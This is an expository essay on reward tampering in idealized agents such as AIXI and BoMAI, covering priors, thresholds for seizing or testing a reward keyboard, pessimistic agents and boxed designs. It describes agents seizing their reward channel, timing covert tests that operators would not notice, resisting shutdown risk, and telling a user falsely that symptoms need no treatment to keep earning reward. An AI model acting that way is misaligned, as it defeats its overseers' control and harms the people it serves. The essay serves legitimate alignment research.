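$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x$$

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run another's programs. A program written for $V$ can run on $U$ with an interpreter for $V$ in front of it. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program it runs. If the two machines are Python and LISP, for instance, the length of a LISP interpreter written in Python gives the limit in one direction, and the length of a Python interpreter written in LISP gives it in the other.

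"Suitable" excludes some machines that can compute every computable function. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describe one that accepts programs only as tally marks, so a 20-bit program may need up to about a million marks, and no fixed constant bounds the extra length for all programs.

Switching machines can change the gap in length between two hypotheses by more than it changes either length, because one hypothesis may get shorter while the other gets longer. If an interpreter for $V$ on $U$ has length $a$ and one for $U$ on $V$ has length $b$, the gap can change by up to $a + b$ bits. With two interpreters of 300 bits each, the theorem doesn't imply that the key hypothesis's 50-bit lead over the task hypothesis becomes a 550-bit deficit, but it doesn't rule that out. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that an additive constant in length becomes a multiplicative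 constant in probability weight. A 600-bit change therefore corresponds to a factor of about $10^{180}$.

Kolmogorov expected different machines to agree more closely than the theorem guarantees. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes his view that estimates from different "reasonable" machines should agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Even then, the choice of machine can decide a comparison in which the gap is 15, 50 or 80 bits. According to *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016), the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice. According to *LT^2C^2* (2013), the choice of machine is a fundamental problem for short sequences, since for any given sequence some machine gives it the lowest possible complexity. A designer could also build a machine that encodes any one reward rule in a bit or two.

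For most uses of the universal prior, the choice of machine does little harm, because accumulating evidence eventually outweighs the constant. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors to the prior's predictions, however long the run. Evidence can also outweigh an advantage that the machine gives the task hypothesis. If an odd machine favored it by 500 bits over a key hypothesis that predicted every mistake, then at 0.081 bits per rating the advantage would disappear after about 6,200 ratings.

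Honest work provides no evidence that separates the key hypothesis from the untouched-operator hypothesis, so the odds between them still depend on the constant from the choice of universal machine for as long as the agent leaves the equipment alone. The invariance theorem is therefore least helpful in the comparison that matters most for reward seizure.

### Two priors that mislead AIXI

The choice of universal prior matters more when the agent can act. Leike and Hutter proved in their paper on bad priors that AIXI cannot have an invariance theorem. They constructed two universal priors under which AIXI performs very badly, though both are formally legitimate because they give positive weight to every computable environment.

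The **indifference prior** applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles and a finite set of actions. If there are two actions, 0 and 1, every program for the new machine must begin with $m$ extra bits, one for each cycle. The machine swaps the agent's action for the other one if that cycle's bit is 1, leaves it unchanged if the bit is 0, and then passes the result to an ordinary universal machine.

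Suppose action 0 submits a translation and action 1 presses the key. All strings of $m$ bits have equal weight, so in each cycle half of the weight is on programs that carry out the agent's choice and half is on programs that do the opposite. The two actions therefore have the same expected reward. Experience doesn't help, because whether the machine swapped the action in one cycle reveals nothing about the bit for the next. Every policy is optimal throughout the agent's life, and the agent's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. The machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. The theorem no longer holds if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

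The **dogmatic prior** has a more direct bearing on tampering. Choose any computable policy $\pi$ for the agent and any small number $\varepsilon$ greater than zero. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture, the average of all world-models weighted by their prior. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

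$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

As long as the agent obeys $\pi$, the two parts make the same predictions, so $\nu$ keeps a share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the total weight. Deviating earns nothing if $\nu$ is right and at most 1 per cycle if $\xi$ is right, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The theorem therefore states that after any history in which the agent has followed $\pi$, and from which $\xi$ expects an average reward above $\varepsilon$ for continuing to do so, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one. (With discounting, the average gives later rewards less weight.)

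Let $\pi$ be honest translation, and suppose its expected average reward under $\xi$ is 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent is about 91 percent sure that any departure from honest work means zero reward forever. Departing is worth at most 0.09 and continuing is worth 0.5, so the agent keeps translating and never learns that this belief is false. As long as translating keeps bringing reward, it leaves the keyboard alone, even if pressing the key would have brought the maximum reward for the rest of its life.

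Let $\pi$ be the policy of going straight to the keyboard and holding down key 1. The same construction gives a universal prior under which AIXI follows $\pi$ from its first cycle, provided that $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the average reward expected from $\pi$ under $\xi$. The agent has no evidence yet that the keys affect reward. It tampers because it expects every alternative to lead to zero reward. If the operators disconnect the keyboard and the agent receives no reward for long enough, the expected reward under $\xi$ may fall below $\varepsilon$. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the agent follows $\pi$, but by that point the agent has already tried to tamper.

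Leike and Hutter strengthen the result for an agent with a finite lifetime. For any policy, computable or not, some universal prior makes it the only optimal one throughout that lifetime. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine. The prediction that AIXI would seize its reward also depends on that choice and can't follow from AIXI's definition alone, because the definition allows both priors under which the agent would seize its reward and priors under which it wouldn't.

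The same dependence appears in more recent work that turns fear of novelty into a safeguard. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study an agent whose prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, although real rewards never fall below zero. They prove that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E) + C}$$

then the agent's own optimizing policy never triggers an event $E$ before one of its trusted mentors does. The constant $C$ depends on the machine, and they don't specify its value. If it were 20, $L$ would have to be about a million times larger than if it were zero. If it were 300, the factor would be about $10^{90}$.

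### Natural machines

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose such machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their two priors are unnatural, and hope the examples will guide the search for a natural one. One machine swaps the agent's actions for no reason, and the other gives special treatment to a policy its designer picked in advance. Ordinary programming languages have no such features. If natural machines exclude these cases, the original arguments about length could still hold.

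Excluding such machines by a general rule is harder. One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and some ordinary reference machine can run each other's programs with short interpreters. This rule excludes the indifference prior's machine, because running ordinary programs on it takes $m$ extra bits, or a million bits for a lifetime of a million cycles.

It works much less well against the dogmatic prior. Running ordinary programs on that machine takes $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits, rounded up, which is only 4 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The ordinary hypotheses all remain, barely longer than before, but the agent ignores them because the threatening environment has become even shorter. A third bad prior, in Leike's thesis, adds no bits in this direction, although it stops a computable approximation of AIXI from taking any action.

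In the other direction, the interpreter has to include a description of the policy $\pi$, so a limit on the interpreter's length excludes elaborate dogmas, such as honest translation, but allows simple ones. But a designer can keep the agent away from the keyboard without describing a complete policy, by having $\nu$ give zero reward after the agent presses any key and behave normally otherwise. The proof still holds as long as some policy that avoids the keys has an expected reward above $\varepsilon$.

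Suppose this clause against pressing keys takes 40 bits, as in an earlier example. A machine with the clause built in might then differ from an ordinary one by about 50 bits. A machine with the opposite clause, under which reward is 0 forever unless the agent presses a key in its first cycle, would differ by about as much. Both differences are within the hundreds of bits that Kolmogorov tolerated, yet the agent would behave in opposite ways depending on which of the two machines was used.

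A tighter limit still leaves open which reference machine to measure from. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing one. According to Leike and Hutter, he considered the probability that one machine simulates another, which is higher when the interpreter is shorter, and looked for a stationary distribution, a set of weights over all machines that this process leaves unchanged. These weights would have favored machines that others can simulate with short interpreters, but Müller found that no stationary distribution exists.

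To be useful in the dispute over reward, a criterion of naturalness would have to ensure that acceptable machines disagree by less than the gap between the hypotheses. If a check for interference takes 80 bits, the criterion must fix lengths to within a few dozen bits, which is far more precise than Kolmogorov hoped for. If the check takes 5,000 bits, a looser criterion is enough, and the key hypothesis would be simpler than the untouched-operator hypothesis on every machine within a few hundred bits of an ordinary one. The criterion would also have to cover hypotheses that differ only in what they predict for actions the agent never takes. Good predictions can't show that a machine is natural here, because the dogmatic prior predicts an obedient agent's experience as well as the ordinary prior does.

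The reasons for preferring a machine would also have to be independent of the result, since it would be circular to reject one because its agent tampers or accept one because its agent behaves well. A partial test that avoids this circularity would be to write the competing reward rules in several simple languages designed for other purposes and see whether the same rule is shorter in all of them. Hutter proposes a similar count for two theories in physics, the standard model with gravity and string theory, and expects it to take a major effort. The count would be even harder for reward rules, because physicists can already write down their equations, but nobody has defined interference precisely enough to measure the definition's length.

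## How much weight the reward-seizure prediction needs

AIXI can act on a hypothesis without being sure of it. It compares what it might gain by controlling its reward with what it already earns by doing its task as intended, and this comparison sets the minimum weight the mechanism hypothesis needs before the agent tampers with the equipment. The minimum is high if the agent has a single, irreversible chance, and can be very low if it can run a test first.

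### Seizing without a test

Suppose the translation agent has two hypotheses left, the mechanism hypothesis with weight $p$ and the intended-task hypothesis with weight $1-p$. Under both, honest work earns an average reward of $r$ per step. The maximum reward per step is 1, and $H$ steps remain. If the agent seizes the keyboard, it can never go back to translating. It gets 1 in every remaining step if the mechanism hypothesis is right, and nothing if the intended-task hypothesis is right.

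Seizing has an expected total reward of $pH$ and working has $rH$, so the agent seizes the keyboard only if

$$p > r$$

The horizon $H$ cancels because a longer future raises both totals in proportion. An agent that earns 0.9 per step must be more than 90 percent sure of the mechanism hypothesis. If the two hypotheses have predicted the past equally well, the mechanism program must be at least 3.2 bits shorter than its rival. At this reward level, Ring and Orseau's bound for the delusion box is almost the same, about 91 percent.

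The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that seizing the keyboard ends the translating. Suppose instead that the agent could still do well enough at the task afterwards to earn $s$ per step on the intended-task hypothesis. It would then seize if

$$p > \frac{r-s}{1-s}$$

With $r = 0.9$, the threshold falls to 0.5 when $s$ is 0.8, and to about 0.09 when $s$ is 0.89. If the agent can hold down the key without translating any worse, the threshold is zero, since it loses nothing by doing both.

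Cohen makes a similar point about an agent that cannot test its hypotheses. Such an agent should maximize the weighted average of the rewards the hypotheses predict, and if it is capable enough, it can nearly maximize all of them at once. In the magic box example, it would fix a sheet of paper showing a 1 in front of the camera, guard the sheet, and also work to raise the number on the box.

The untouched-operator hypothesis protects no better against a combined plan of this kind if the operator would have kept pressing 1 for the translations. In practice, people who have lost control of their keyboard may stop sending documents, which would lower $s$. Under a hypothesis where interference itself ends all reward, $s$ stays at zero however well the agent translates.

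### Trying the key first

Now suppose that the agent can run a reversible test. It hands in a bad translation, presses key 1 itself and sees what reward arrives. The whole test, including the preparation, takes $c$ steps without reward and settles which hypothesis is right. If the mechanism hypothesis is right, the agent then takes control and gets 1 in each of the remaining $H - c$ steps. Otherwise it goes back to work and gets $r$. Testing is better than working if

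$$(H-c)\,[\,p + (1-p)\,r\,] > rH$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{cr}{(1-r)(H-c)}$$

The numerator is the reward the agent gives up during the test. The denominator is the extra reward it would collect afterwards if the mechanism hypothesis were right.

With $r = 0.9$, $c = 10$ and $H = 1{,}000{,}000$, the agent needs a confidence of about 0.00009, or one in 11,000, to try the key, compared with 0.9 to seize the keyboard blindly.

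A confident agent would also usually test first. At $p = 0.95$, seizing at once has an expected total of 950,000, compared with about 995,000 for testing first. The agent skips the test only when it is more than about 99.999 percent sure of the mechanism hypothesis.

Odds of 11,000 to 1 correspond to about 13 bits, so the mechanism program could be 13 bits longer than its rival and the agent would still test it. When the threshold is low, the largest deficit that the agent tolerates is approximately

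$$\log_2 H - \log_2 c - \log_2 \frac{r}{1-r}$$

Each doubling of $H$ raises the tolerated deficit by about one bit, and each doubling of $c$ lowers it by about one. Rewarding the agent more for honest work helps only a little, since raising $r$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the tolerated deficit by about 3.5 bits.

A long future therefore makes up for a small disadvantage in program length but not for a large one. To tolerate the billion-to-one odds in Cohen's example, a disadvantage of 30 bits, the agent would need about $10^{11}$ steps ahead of it, or some 3,000 years at one step per second. A disadvantage of 80 bits would require about $10^{26}$ steps, and one of 300 bits, which a change of universal machine might produce, would require about $10^{92}$.

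Predicting reward seizure doesn't require knowing which program is a few bits shorter. If the mechanism hypothesis is shorter, or at most about a dozen bits longer, a long-lived agent will test it when the test sacrifices little reward. If it is a hundred bits longer, no realistic horizon is long enough to make the test worthwhile.

The threshold also rises as the agent works. Days of honest work don't change $p$ if both hypotheses predict them equally well, but $H$ shrinks, so an agent that declines a test today has slightly less reason to run the same test tomorrow. New equipment can lower the threshold. If someone installs a robot arm beside the keyboard and a test then uses 10 steps instead of 10,000, the threshold drops from 0.09 to 0.00009.

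### When a test is cheap

Cohen's argument assumes that a test exists that sacrifices little reward under both hypotheses. He defends this by pointing out that only the plan that sacrifices the least reward matters. Anyone who denies that a very advanced agent has such a test must rule out every plan it might find, which is hard to do for any particular setting. When he gave optimistic estimates for his assumption about bias, he also gave a 30 percent chance that this assumption fails for at least 30 percent of such agents, and a 3 percent chance that it fails for at least 90 percent.

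By this formula, a test is "cheap" enough to be worth running only if $c$ is less than $(1-r)H$, whatever the value of $p$. For an agent with a million steps left and a reward of 0.9, this limit is 100,000 steps. The table changes one condition of the original example at a time.

| Condition | Lowest $p$ at which the agent tests | Deficit tolerated (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.00009 | 13.4 |
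| Honest work earns 0.99 | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| Control of the mechanism would earn only 0.91 | 0.0009 | 10.1 |
| Test takes 1,000 steps | 0.009 | 6.8 |
| Only 1,000 steps remain | 0.09 | 3.3 |
| Test carries a 1 percent risk of shutdown | 0.09 | 3.3 |

The risk of shutdown works differently from an ordinary cost. Let $q$ be the probability that the operators notice the test and shut the agent down for good. If the horizon is long enough for the steps spent on the test to be negligible, the agent tests only if

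$$p > \frac{qr}{(1-q)(1-r)}$$

The threshold no longer depends on $H$ because the agent now risks its whole future on the test, so a longer future increases the possible loss along with the possible gain. With $r = 0.9$, a 1 percent risk raises the threshold a thousandfold. At a risk of 10 percent or more, the agent never tests.

Vigilant operators can thus deter a test more effectively than a large sacrifice of reward can. But the agent chooses which test to run, and one that looks like an accident carries little risk. For example, covering a camera with a sheet of paper for a second might not alarm anybody. In the original example, a shutdown risk of one in 100,000 reduces the agent's expected reward by about as much as losing ten steps of work. Cohen's assumption seems plausible for a long-lived agent that can act in many ways and wait for a safe moment. It is doubtful if an attentive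 person inspects the agent's every action, unless the agent can find a test that the inspector would not recognize.

The agent can also test the hypotheses without giving anything up. If it watches a technician press keys while repairing the keyboard, it may see rewards that have nothing to do with translations. This would count against the intended-task hypothesis. The untouched-operator hypothesis would still fit, since the technician's presses can be treated like any other fault that the agent did not cause.

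Knowing whether the mechanism hypothesis is true is useful only if the agent would act on it. If the operators could always take back the keyboard, control might bring an average reward of 0.5, less than honest work. The agent would then have no reason to test the hypothesis, even if it were nearly certain of it. The knowledge has some value if control would bring an average reward of 0.91, and a lot if it would bring 1.

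One successful press doesn't rule out hypotheses on which a brief press brings reward but a full seizure ends it forever. The agent then has to apply the first threshold, $p > r$, to the remaining hypotheses. If such a hypothesis needs an extra clause of 40 bits, its share of the weight is about a trillionth and the agent goes ahead with the seizure.

### Short horizons

With $r = 0.9$ and a ten-step test, an agent with 100 steps or fewer left never tests. Many agents discount the future instead of having a fixed end. They count a reward $k$ steps away at $\gamma^k$ of its value, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. This works much like a horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps that moves with the agent. If $\gamma$ is 0.999, the threshold for the ten-step test is about 0.09, however long the agent runs.

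Cohen and colleagues (2022) discuss this kind of shortsightedness, which they call myopia, as one way to prevent an agent from interfering with its reward. Myopia doesn't change the agent's hypotheses about the source of its reward, but it makes them not worth testing. A short horizon also limits what the agent can do for its operators, and Cohen expects that many people and organizations will want agents that plan over the long term.

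### Beliefs that honest work never corrects

Suppose $p$ is 0.00005, just below the threshold in the original example, so the agent decides against the test. After another half a million honest steps, the agent may predict its rewards perfectly, but $p$ is still 0.00005 because both hypotheses predicted those steps equally well.

This is compatible with theorems about learning. Cohen and Hutter prove that a Bayesian agent's top-ranked world-models eventually agree with the truth about everything that could happen next, given how the agent behaves. A model in which the key brings no reward meets this requirement if nobody presses the key. Another of their lemmas extends the agreement to other ways of behaving, but only if the agent behaves in those ways with at least some fixed probability. An agent that pressed the key at random once in every 10,000 steps would learn what the key does. AIXI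 picks the action with the highest expected reward, so it may never press the key.

If the agent wrongly believes that flipping some switch on the wall brings a reward of 1, it flips the switch and learns otherwise. A false belief about an untried action lasts only if it makes the action look unattractive, as under the dogmatic prior. This can favor the operators if the agent falsely believes the key is useless or fatal.

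Forcing the agent to try everything would be a dangerous solution, because some actions lead to traps it can't escape, and a learner can't discover which actions those are without taking them. Cohen and Hutter note that traps make it impossible, in general environments, to guarantee a limit on how much reward a learner loses compared with the best policy. They also cite their own earlier work, which shows that an agent guaranteed to become optimal eventually in every such environment can't behave safely.

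### Planning with the most probable model

The threshold for testing is low because AIXI averages over its hypotheses. A simpler agent might plan with only its most probable world-model, treating it as certain. For this agent, the size of $p$ is irrelevant and only the ranking of its models matters.

Suppose the mechanism program is one bit shorter than its rival, which gives it a weight of two thirds. The simpler agent seizes the keyboard without testing first, even if honest work earns 0.9. AIXI tests first, and keeps working honestly if no test is available. If the mechanism program is instead one bit longer, its weight is one third. AIXI still tests, but the simpler agent never does, because it expects to learn nothing from a test.

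A difference of one bit therefore reverses the simpler agent's behavior. The way the mechanism hypothesis is split up may also matter. Suppose versions based on the key, the signal and the memory cell have 20 percent of the weight each, and the intended-task hypothesis has the remaining 40 percent. When AIXI evaluates controlling the whole chain, it adds the three weights and acts on the combined 60 percent. The simpler agent picks the intended-task hypothesis and translates.

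### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent considers several models at once but doesn't average them. A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets its pessimism. At each step the agent ranks its world-models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across this set is best:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

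Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it has taken, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the average future reward that model $\nu$ predicts for policy $\pi$.

Suppose two models remain. Under the keyboard model, which has 93 percent of the weight, reward is the number entered at the keyboard. Under the benign model, which has 7 percent, reward follows the operators' satisfaction, which would collapse if the agent took the keyboard from them. If $\beta$ is 0.95, the keyboard model alone has too little weight, so the agent includes both. The table gives the average reward per step for three plans, using the original example's ten-step test and million-step horizon and assuming the operators don't mind the test.

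| Plan | Keyboard model | Benign model | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate honestly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Seize the keyboard | 1 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Test the key, then decide | 0.99999 | 0.89999 | 0.993 | 0.89999 |

AIXI chooses the test because it goes by the weighted average across models, while the pessimistic agent goes by the worst case and chooses honest work. The pessimistic agent rejects seizure by a wide margin but the test by only a tiny one, because under the benign model the test just wastes ten steps. That margin would be larger if the test also annoyed the operators.

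The harmless model needs far less weight to stop the pessimistic agent than to stop AIXI, where 7 percent doesn't prevent the test. Any weight of at least $1-\beta$ guarantees that the model is in the pessimistic agent's set. A keyboard model with 93 percent of the weight can't override it, because the agent doesn't average the models in the set by weight. But if $\beta$ were 0.9, the keyboard model would be the only model in the set, and the agent would seize the keyboard.

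The required pessimism, $\beta$, rises steeply as the benign model gets longer relative to the keyboard model. If it is 13 bits longer, $\beta$ has to be about 0.9999. If it is 80 bits longer, $\beta$ must be within $10^{-24}$ of 1. The benign model rules out only seizures that would displease the operators.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem uses a different harmless model, the $\mu_E$ that adds to the true model a clause ending all reward after an event $E$. The probability that the agent is ever the first to bring about $E$ is at most

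$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the model's prior weight. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. It only has to be an event that a program could detect within the computing limits that the agent allows its models.

Suppose the true model starts with half of the total weight and the clause about $E$ adds 40 bits. For a bound of 1 percent, the agent must be so pessimistic that $1-\beta$ is about $5 \times 10^{-15}$. If the agent starts with no experience and the true model is thousands of bits long, the required value is vastly smaller. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting a trusted mentor choose the agent's actions for a while, then using the agent's resulting beliefs as its prior, which could give the true model a large share of the weight.

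The mentor, a person or a policy known to be safe, also keeps the agent from getting stuck. The agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. It lets the mentor decide if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In their example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.5, and the agent learns to favor the first.

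The theorem applies to both good and bad novelties, so strong pessimism also limits useful new behavior. As a rough rule, Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to act on a pattern in its environment if its confidence in the pattern exceeds $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 99 percent, they think it would often outperform people, who overlook many patterns that warrant that much confidence. At the level of pessimism calculated above, very few patterns would qualify, and the agent would probably do little that its mentor hadn't shown it. The agent is also an idealization, like AIXI, and they offer no practical algorithm for it.

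### Whether trained systems pursue reward

All these thresholds assume an agent that maximizes reward. Some alignment researchers object that trained systems need not pursue reward at all. Training uses reward to strengthen the behavior that led to it, so a system rewarded for translating may come to care about translations. It might know that the key brings reward and still leave it alone, just as most people avoid cocaine even though they know it would feel good.

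Cohen replies that people are a poor comparison because many of their drives are innate. He also argues that some tasks require pursuing reward. An agent that plays many unfamiliar video games, fifty times each, must work out what raises the score and do it. It would then find that this strategy works elsewhere. The argument is persuasive for systems trained on such tasks, but it doesn't cover every trained system.

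Two results from 2026 are relevant to the objection. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained copies on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what is rewarded by the grader, the process that scores the model's outputs. Later versions tended to side more with the grader against users or developers. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version broke a promise to a supervisor 87 percent of the time when trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when trained to believe that it rewards honesty. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time in the first case and 24 percent in the second.

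Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Both results concern neural networks shaped by training, and neither tests a universal prior or compares the program lengths of reward-source hypotheses.

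## Changing the prior so that the harmless hypothesis wins

A designer could replace the universal prior with one that favours harmless reward-source hypotheses, whatever the lengths of their programs. The most developed attempt is BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent in a sealed room that Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed and then revised between 2019 and 2021.

### The sealed room

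BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with a human operator and a single door. It acts in episodes with a fixed number of steps. In each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI maximizes only the reward of the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets 0 for every remaining step.

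If the translation agent worked in such a room, it could persuade the operator to go out and hire someone to seize the keyboard, but the episode's rewards would be final once the door opened. Cohen and colleagues conclude that BoMAI has nothing to gain from power over the outside world. In the forum discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen sketched a room that might be secure enough. It is a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a vacuum around each inner box and explosives that go off if air leaks in. The operator types by blocking laser beams.

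The room doesn't protect the operator from BoMAI, which would have every reason to hypnotize her into typing 1s if it could. Wei Dai gave a milder example in the same discussion. If someone asked BoMAI whether their symptoms needed emergency treatment, it would answer "no" even if they did, because a "yes" would make the operator leave the room and end the episode's rewards. Dai also objected to Cohen calling such an agent "benign", and Cohen later used "unambitious" in the paper's title instead.

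The harmless hypothesis in this design is therefore still a mechanism hypothesis, namely that reward is the number the operator types. It is harmless only in that the mechanism is inside the room. Dai worried that this might not be enough, since BoMAI could convince the operator of very persuasive bad ideas, which the operator could spread after leaving. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely, because BoMAI would have no reason to aim for it.

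Like the pessimistic agent, BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions, but it does so for a whole episode at a time. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. It also has similar guarantees, namely that it defers less and less often and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

In all other episodes, BoMAI plans with its single most probable world-model, so the prior only has to ensure that a harmless model becomes and remains the most probable.

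### Given numbers and stored numbers

Even if outside events can't change an episode's rewards, BoMAI still has to learn this. An early version of *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* sets out two programs that it might learn instead:

- $\nu^*$ simulates the world until the operator enters a reward, and outputs that number.
- $\nu^\dagger$ simulates the world for a further year, and then outputs the number stored for that step in the memory of BoMAI's computer.

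If nobody ever edits the memory, both programs fit all of BoMAI's experience, but they lead to different plans. Under $\nu^\dagger$, BoMAI would benefit from tricking the operator into starting something outside, such as another artificial agent, that would gain power during the year and change the stored rewards to 1. The rewards are stored in silicon, which Cohen and colleagues call "a famously mutable substrate".

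These are the key hypothesis and the memory-cell hypothesis again. The difference between them hardly mattered for AIXI, because an agent that controlled the whole chain could both press the key and set the cell. It matters for BoMAI because the operator types the number during the episode, but someone could edit the memory long after the episode ends.

$\nu^*$ may not be the true model, either. BoMAI updates its beliefs on the history in its memory, so if someone changed a stored reward, the record would agree with $\nu^\dagger$ and contradict $\nu^*$. A prior that favours $\nu^*$ could lose its effect after the first successful edit. Cohen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that nobody has tampered with the computer.

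### The first design and its critics

Cohen's first design penalized slow programs. A world-model's prior weight included the factor $\beta^\ell$, where $\ell$ was the number of computation steps it could use per episode and $\beta$ was between 0 and 1.

Simulating an extra year does not necessarily make $\nu^\dagger$ slower, because that year contains later episodes that any accurate program eventually has to simulate. The work is wasted only if $\nu^\dagger$ wrongly guesses what will happen in those episodes and has to rewind. To make sure that some guesses failed, Cohen added an event that no program could foresee. After each episode, with a fixed probability, the operator had to take a drug that erased her recent memories before she left. The proof then relied on a "Useless Computation Assumption", that some of the work on the wrong future was useless.

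Paul Christiano found a problem with how this prior measured simplicity. Each world-model was a Turing machine, an abstract computer with a finite number of internal states and a tape. Its weight in the prior depended on the length of the shortest program that could print its description. The prior penalized the machine's running time but not the time the program took to print the description. A short program could therefore work out the right predictions for the first $N$ episodes, for every possible sequence of actions, and write them into the description as a lookup table, so that the machine would only have to look up the answers.

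Christiano supposed that an honest simulation takes at least $10^{15}$ steps and that $\beta$ is below 0.999, which makes the penalty for slowness more than a trillion bits. The lookup table avoids nearly all of this penalty and adds only the few bits needed to specify $N$. The prior is meant to favour fast programs, but it would not really do so until there were so many episodes that specifying a large enough $N$ took about a trillion bits. Such a number is larger than any that a much shorter program can print.

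Cohen conceded that he had not noticed how bad the problem was before the limit. A May 2019 revision made the weight depend on the machine's number of states instead, so a program could no longer include a huge table with a penalty of only a few bits.

The same revision also renamed the "Natural Prior Assumption", which Cohen had used in the original proof to exclude world-models that predict well for a long time and then change course. A commenter had called it the "No Grue Assumption", after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far fits "green" and "grue" equally well. Likewise, the key hypothesis and its variant with a clause against pressing keys fit the evidence so far equally well.

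The commenter doubted that any universal machine satisfied the assumption. Cohen suggested one that reads its programs as descriptions in English, reasoning that English is very good for describing our world. He admitted the intuition was vague. His proposal also closely resembles choosing a natural machine by hand, which nobody has found a principled way to do. When the paper came out in February 2020, Cohen announced that the drug, the Useless Computation Assumption and the No Grue Assumption were no longer necessary. The new design penalized memory instead of time.

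### A penalty on memory

In the new design, each world-model is a Turing machine that alternates between two phases. During an episode it reads BoMAI's actions and outputs observations and rewards, but it can use only a short tape of $\ell$ cells as working memory. Between episodes it can also use a tape of unlimited length, but it can't output anything. In the 2020 version, the prior weight of a world-model $\nu$ satisfies

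$$w(\nu) \propto \beta^\ell$$

so each additional cell multiplies the weight by $\beta$. The weight also depends on the machine itself, in a way that the 2020 paper leaves unspecified.

A program can wait until an episode is over to simulate what happened outside during it, leaving the outside world on the unlimited tape and using the short tape only for the room. This works for $\nu^*$ because nothing outside can affect what the operator types before the door opens. But $\nu^\dagger$ has to compute what will happen outside over the next year before it can output a reward, so it must fit that computation onto the short tape.

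Suppose that, apart from the memory penalty, $\nu^\dagger$ has an advantage of 80 bits, but that it needs 50 more cells. (Both numbers are invented.) With $\beta = 1/2$, each cell costs one bit, and $\nu^\dagger$ is still 30 bits ahead. With $\beta = 1/4$, each cell costs two bits, and $\nu^*$ leads by 20. In general, if the harmful model has an advantage of $D$ bits and needs $\Delta$ more cells, the harmless one leads when

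$$\Delta \cdot \log_2 \frac{1}{\beta} > D$$

If $\Delta$ is at least one cell, a small enough $\beta$ reverses any fixed advantage. The designer then only needs to know which program needs more memory, not which is shorter.

In 2021 Cohen and colleagues specified the rest of the prior. For a machine with $S$ internal states, the weight is now

$$w(\nu) \propto \frac{1}{S^2 N_S}\, \beta^{\,\ell + \log_2 S}$$

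where $N_S$ is the number of machines with $S$ states. The fraction gives machines with many states less weight, and treats all machines with the same number of states equally. The exponent counts states as memory, because a machine can also store information in which state it is in. Doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell, so a machine with 1,000 cells and 1,024 states uses a total of 1,010 units of space. If the states were free, a program might avoid the penalty by moving some of its memory from the tape into its states.

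### Benign world-models

To prove anything about harmless models, Cohen and colleagues had to define them without looking inside the programs. They start with features, which assign numbers between 0 and 1 to states of the world. The number the operator typed last is one example. A world-model models a feature if, for every possible sequence of actions, its rewards have the same probabilities as the feature's values would have in reality.

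A world-model is **benign** if it models some feature whose value in an episode does not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. The number the operator types meets this condition, but the number in the computer's memory a year later does not, because BoMAI may have led people outside to change it.

Benign models do not have to be accurate or useful. The definition allows almost any feature of the room, including one that equals 1 whenever the screen shows an arbitrary string of digits. BoMAI might then spend an episode printing digits, as in Christiano's example of arbitrary triggers, but it would have no reason to interfere with the outside world.

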